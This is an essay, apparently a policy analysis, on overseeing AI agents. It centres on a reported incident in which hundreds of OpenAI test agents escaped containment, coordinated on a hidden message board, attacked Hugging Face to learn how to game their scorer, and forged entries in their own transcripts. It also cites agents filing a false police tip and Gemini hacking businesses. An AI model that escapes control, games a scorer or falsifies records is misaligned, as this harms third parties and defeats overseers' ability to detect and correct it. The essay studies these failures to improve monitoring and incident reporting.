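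Five samples can show an outsider what a test was like, but they will probably miss rare misbehaviour. If an agent tampers with its records in 7 percent of runs, five random runs have about a 30 percent chance of including a case. If it does so in 1 percent of runs, the chance is about 5 percent. The samples also may not show how the agent reasoned. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to test how well others can monitor their models, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

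A bigger weakness is that the report is due when a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the report might never have covered it. For an agent, the more important moment is when it first gets tools, even if only the developer's staff are using it.

OpenAI had some evidence at that point, but not enough. In late June, agents in the same kind of evaluation took control of an internal service, and OpenAI shut the service down on 5 July. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through a different weakness. A developer that restarts such a test should have to show that the agents are unlikely to find another way out, and that somebody will notice quickly if they do.

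### A readable record while it works

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that this system wasn't running at the time, so the incident doesn't show that monitoring fails. OpenAI made its estimate with hindsight, but the claim is plausible because an agent's written reasoning may reveal the purpose of actions that look routine individually.

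Even if an agent's records are readable, someone has to review them. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and an automated monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. Staff would get about 50 false alarms a day. They could clear these faster if each flagged action came with the agent's reason for it. But people often accept reasons that merely sound good, so the reason should refer to something they can check, such as the instruction the agent was following.

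Whoever reads the agents' record also needs the authority to act on it. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents using an internal service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. A rule that required only a readable record would have changed nothing here. The rule would also need to specify who must see an alarm, and when they must halt the agents until someone has explained what the agents are doing.

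### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited three outside investigators: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on the premises and had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, along with a copy of the main message board. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

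The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had blamed one or two agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could see what was happening to its own systems, but only OpenAI held the records needed to work out which agents had taken part.

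METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Early reports, including one in The Decoder, had said that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and they were looking for a general method of cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, a check that OpenAI hadn't set up.

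This shows how much an explanation can add to a log of actions. Investigators with only the log would have seen a break-in that looked like theft, and might have recommended locking up the answers. That would have left the agents with impossible tasks and the same reason to investigate the scorer. The transcripts also showed that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers.

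These reasons come from the agents' own writing, which may not reflect why they acted. They are still better evidence than answers given when asked afterwards, because the agents wrote them while acting, and the investigators could compare them with the messages and actions of hundreds of other agents. But agreement among hundreds of agents is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because about 95 percent of them ran on the same model.

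The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. In 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, METR found that the recorded action or its result wasn't the real one. All of these were small, obvious tests of the technique, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought, though one of them wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Investigators can hardly count on the next group of agents to leave theirs alone. An agent's record should therefore be stored where the agent can't reach it, and investigators should be able to compare it with a second record, such as the network's own log.

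Other gaps had more ordinary causes. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't access it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it removed the main advantage AI systems have over people as subjects of an investigation. With a suitably isolated copy, researchers could have repeated the test with solvable tasks, or without messages from other agents, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Henry adds that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any attempt to read the model's activations.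 He accepts that this was only partly a choice, since the tools for reading such a long and complicated episode are still immature.

The amount of text limited the investigators most. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only two million, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read them all. So the investigators relied on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. According to Fortune (2026), Greenblatt later complained that this analysis often left out important details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to follow.

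METR's AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. An attacking agent had written an innocent-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and one analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Investigators should at least use analysts built on a different model, ideally from another developer.

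METR's account is good on what happened and fairly good on what the agents were trying to do. It doesn't explain why the agents were like this, because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those are the answers a developer most needs to prevent the next incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. The investigations would cover how training produced the motives behind the incidents.

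### What developers must report

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but the law may not have required it to. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the legal definition covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the incident, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

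It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The AI Office had a firmer basis for asking about the incident because OpenAI released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, but that model accounted for only about one in twenty of the attacking agents. LawAI argues that once one model brings an incident within the Act, the report has to cover every model that played a significant part. Even so, an attack by unreleased models alone might go unreported. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

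American state laws require less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether this happened without investigating, and that reports are meant to supply that kind of information. A required report needs little more than a date and a short summary. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that the laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

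Arnold and Llerena say a useful report would state how hard the agents' enclosure was to escape, what instructions they had, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there had been similar incidents before. LawAI wants California to be able to demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and make developers preserve evidence for five years. Preserving evidence is cheap and probably the most urgent of these, since nobody can explain an incident without the records.

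### Should capability wait for scrutiny?

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take the firmer position that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability, people's ability to examine what an AI system is doing, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents elsewhere. In one of these, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. In another, Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

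*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey the law. To tell whether an agent has done so, people need to be able to examine its reasoning, because the law often depends on what someone knew or intended. For example, a person who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake isn't a thief. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts showed that agents knew they were exceeding their task. Without any written reasoning, the same actions could have looked like a mistake.

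A legislature could avoid the question of intent by making developers pay for any damage their agents cause. Hugging Face would then need to prove only whose agents they were. But compensation comes too late for the worst harms, and it doesn't show anyone how to prevent a repeat.

Taken literally, O'Keefe and Winter's principle would also rule out much ordinary progress, since better pretraining seems to increase what models can do without writing anything down. A more workable version would require the developer to make up for any lost visibility with other evidence, and to limit the agent's access until it has done so.

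Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reaches a similar conclusion in *An Alien Mind*. He says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, so they have to find out by observation, and OpenAI's main method has been to read the chain of thought. As that becomes less reliable, he expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. He says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

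The weak point is "as needed", because OpenAI decides when the need arises and Pachocki names no test result that would oblige it to stop. He published the essay three days after OpenAI released Astra, which the company had found harder to monitor than its predecessor. But he considers Astra significantly better aligned, and he doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. He wants widely mandated safety bars, enforced by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

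### Capability, access and reversibility

A mandatory rule needs a trigger, such as the model's capability. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they took up Pachocki's suggestion to measure capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

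Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is especially relevant to explanation because, although a limit might slow the growth of silent reasoning, more reinforcement learning might make models better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought, as Astra did.

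California's law instead covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but this threshold has a similar problem. LawAI notes that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded it, and expects more efficient training to produce very capable models below it.

An agent's access is relatively easy to observe. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the potential harm from an agent's mistakes grows with its access and the stakes of its task. A bank's agent that can only read loan files is less dangerous than one that can also send money, whichever model it uses. But an agent's actual access may differ from what was intended. The agents at OpenAI, for example, were supposed to have no internet connection and no contact with one another.

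A rule based on reversibility would apply to particular actions. An agent can revise a draft letter, but it can't take back a secret it has published. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents downloaded four private collections of code. The company could change its passwords afterwards, but it couldn't undo the copying. Whether an action is reversible also depends on how soon somebody notices it. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can recover a deleted file only within that time.

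| Trigger | What it could require | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Evidence before first use, including use inside the company | A weak agent that controls payments |
| Access | Constant monitoring and a protected record | Access that the agent obtains for itself |
| Irreversible actions | A person's approval, with reasons, before each one | Small steps that add up, and damage noticed too late |

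The triggers work better together because they miss different things. Suppose the bank has an agent pay out approved loans. If the underlying model is very capable, its developer has to provide evidence about it before the bank sees it. Because the agent can reach the payment system, the bank has to monitor it and keep a record that the agent can't edit. Before a large payment goes out, an employee has to see which loan it belongs to and who approved it. The employee can check both against the bank's files, so a justification is enough at that point, even if the agent's account of its reasoning is unreliable.

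The rule for payments must also apply to totals. If the bank required approval only for payments above €1,000, an agent could send 500 payments of €20 and move €10,000 without any employee seeing a reason.

### Accounts too sensitive to publish

A full account of an incident may reveal security weaknesses that others could exploit, or details of how a company trains its models. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version and had METR paraphrase others. METR also agreed to say at the start of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so. This practice is worth copying because readers can learn whether the missing material would have changed the conclusions, even if they can't see it.

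Governments have long used stand-ins for the public in such cases. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* calls them "secrecy surrogates", chiefly the legislators and courts that oversee classified work. Their record is mixed. A Just Security article on AI in national security describes a Congress with few staff and limited expertise, and courts that largely defer to the executive. A private explanation achieves little if the surrogate can't understand it.

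AI developers have recently begun to let outside experts examine their systems on others' behalf. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

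The Hugging Face investigation began more than two weeks after the attack and lasted only six days. Embedded assessors could solve both problems, and they could ask for missing records while they still exist. But AI assessors depend on an invitation from the company, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator and can't be sent away because a bank dislikes their findings. METR admits that, while drafting and editing its report, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, although it stands by its conclusions.

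A regulator should therefore be able to receive the assessors' full findings directly and appoint its own experts if a company ends the arrangement. Hugging Face, as the victim, should be told promptly what the agents took and whether they still have access. Other developers need to know about the failure in case they are exposed to it too, but LawAI notes that California's law doesn't let the state share reports with them. A summary is enough for the public, provided it states what is missing.

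### The case for requiring less

Developers have a competitive reason to resist these duties, because one that delays an agent until it can be monitored properly may lose customers to one that doesn't. Pachocki also sees a safety reason to keep building smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. Neither reason shows that a common rule would be wrong. A rule that binds every developer removes much of the disadvantage of delaying, though a national rule can't bind foreign rivals. The cost to small firms is a good reason to require full investigations only for serious incidents. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI can easily afford but a small firm may not be able to.

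A more awkward objection is that mandatory reasoning may be written for show. To avoid this, OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the chain of thought in training. Pachocki says the company also hid it from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect it from such pressure. If a regulator fined developers for every suspicious sentence in an agent's reasoning, developers would have a strong incentive to train such sentences away, and Google's experiment with Gemini suggests that the misbehaviour would remain. Regulators should base penalties on what agents do and how developers respond, and use the reasoning only as evidence. LawAI suggests protecting developers that report incidents from sanctions, as aviation regulators do, which would also make it less risky to keep candid records.

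Others would spend the effort on restricting agents instead. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July without knowing who they were or what they wanted, which supports this view. Restrictions work whether or not an agent accurately reports its reasoning. But the attack happened because OpenAI's restrictions failed, and an agent that can do almost nothing is of little use. A company also can't learn from restrictions whether the agents it has stopped will try again.

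Limiting what an agent can do on its own can reduce how much explanation it needs to give. If a bank's agent only prepares payments and an employee sends them, the employee can check each one against the loan file, and the bank can tolerate not fully understanding the agent's reasoning. If the agent sends the money itself, no employee checks the payment first, and the bank has to rely on whatever it can learn about the agent's reasons before the money goes out.
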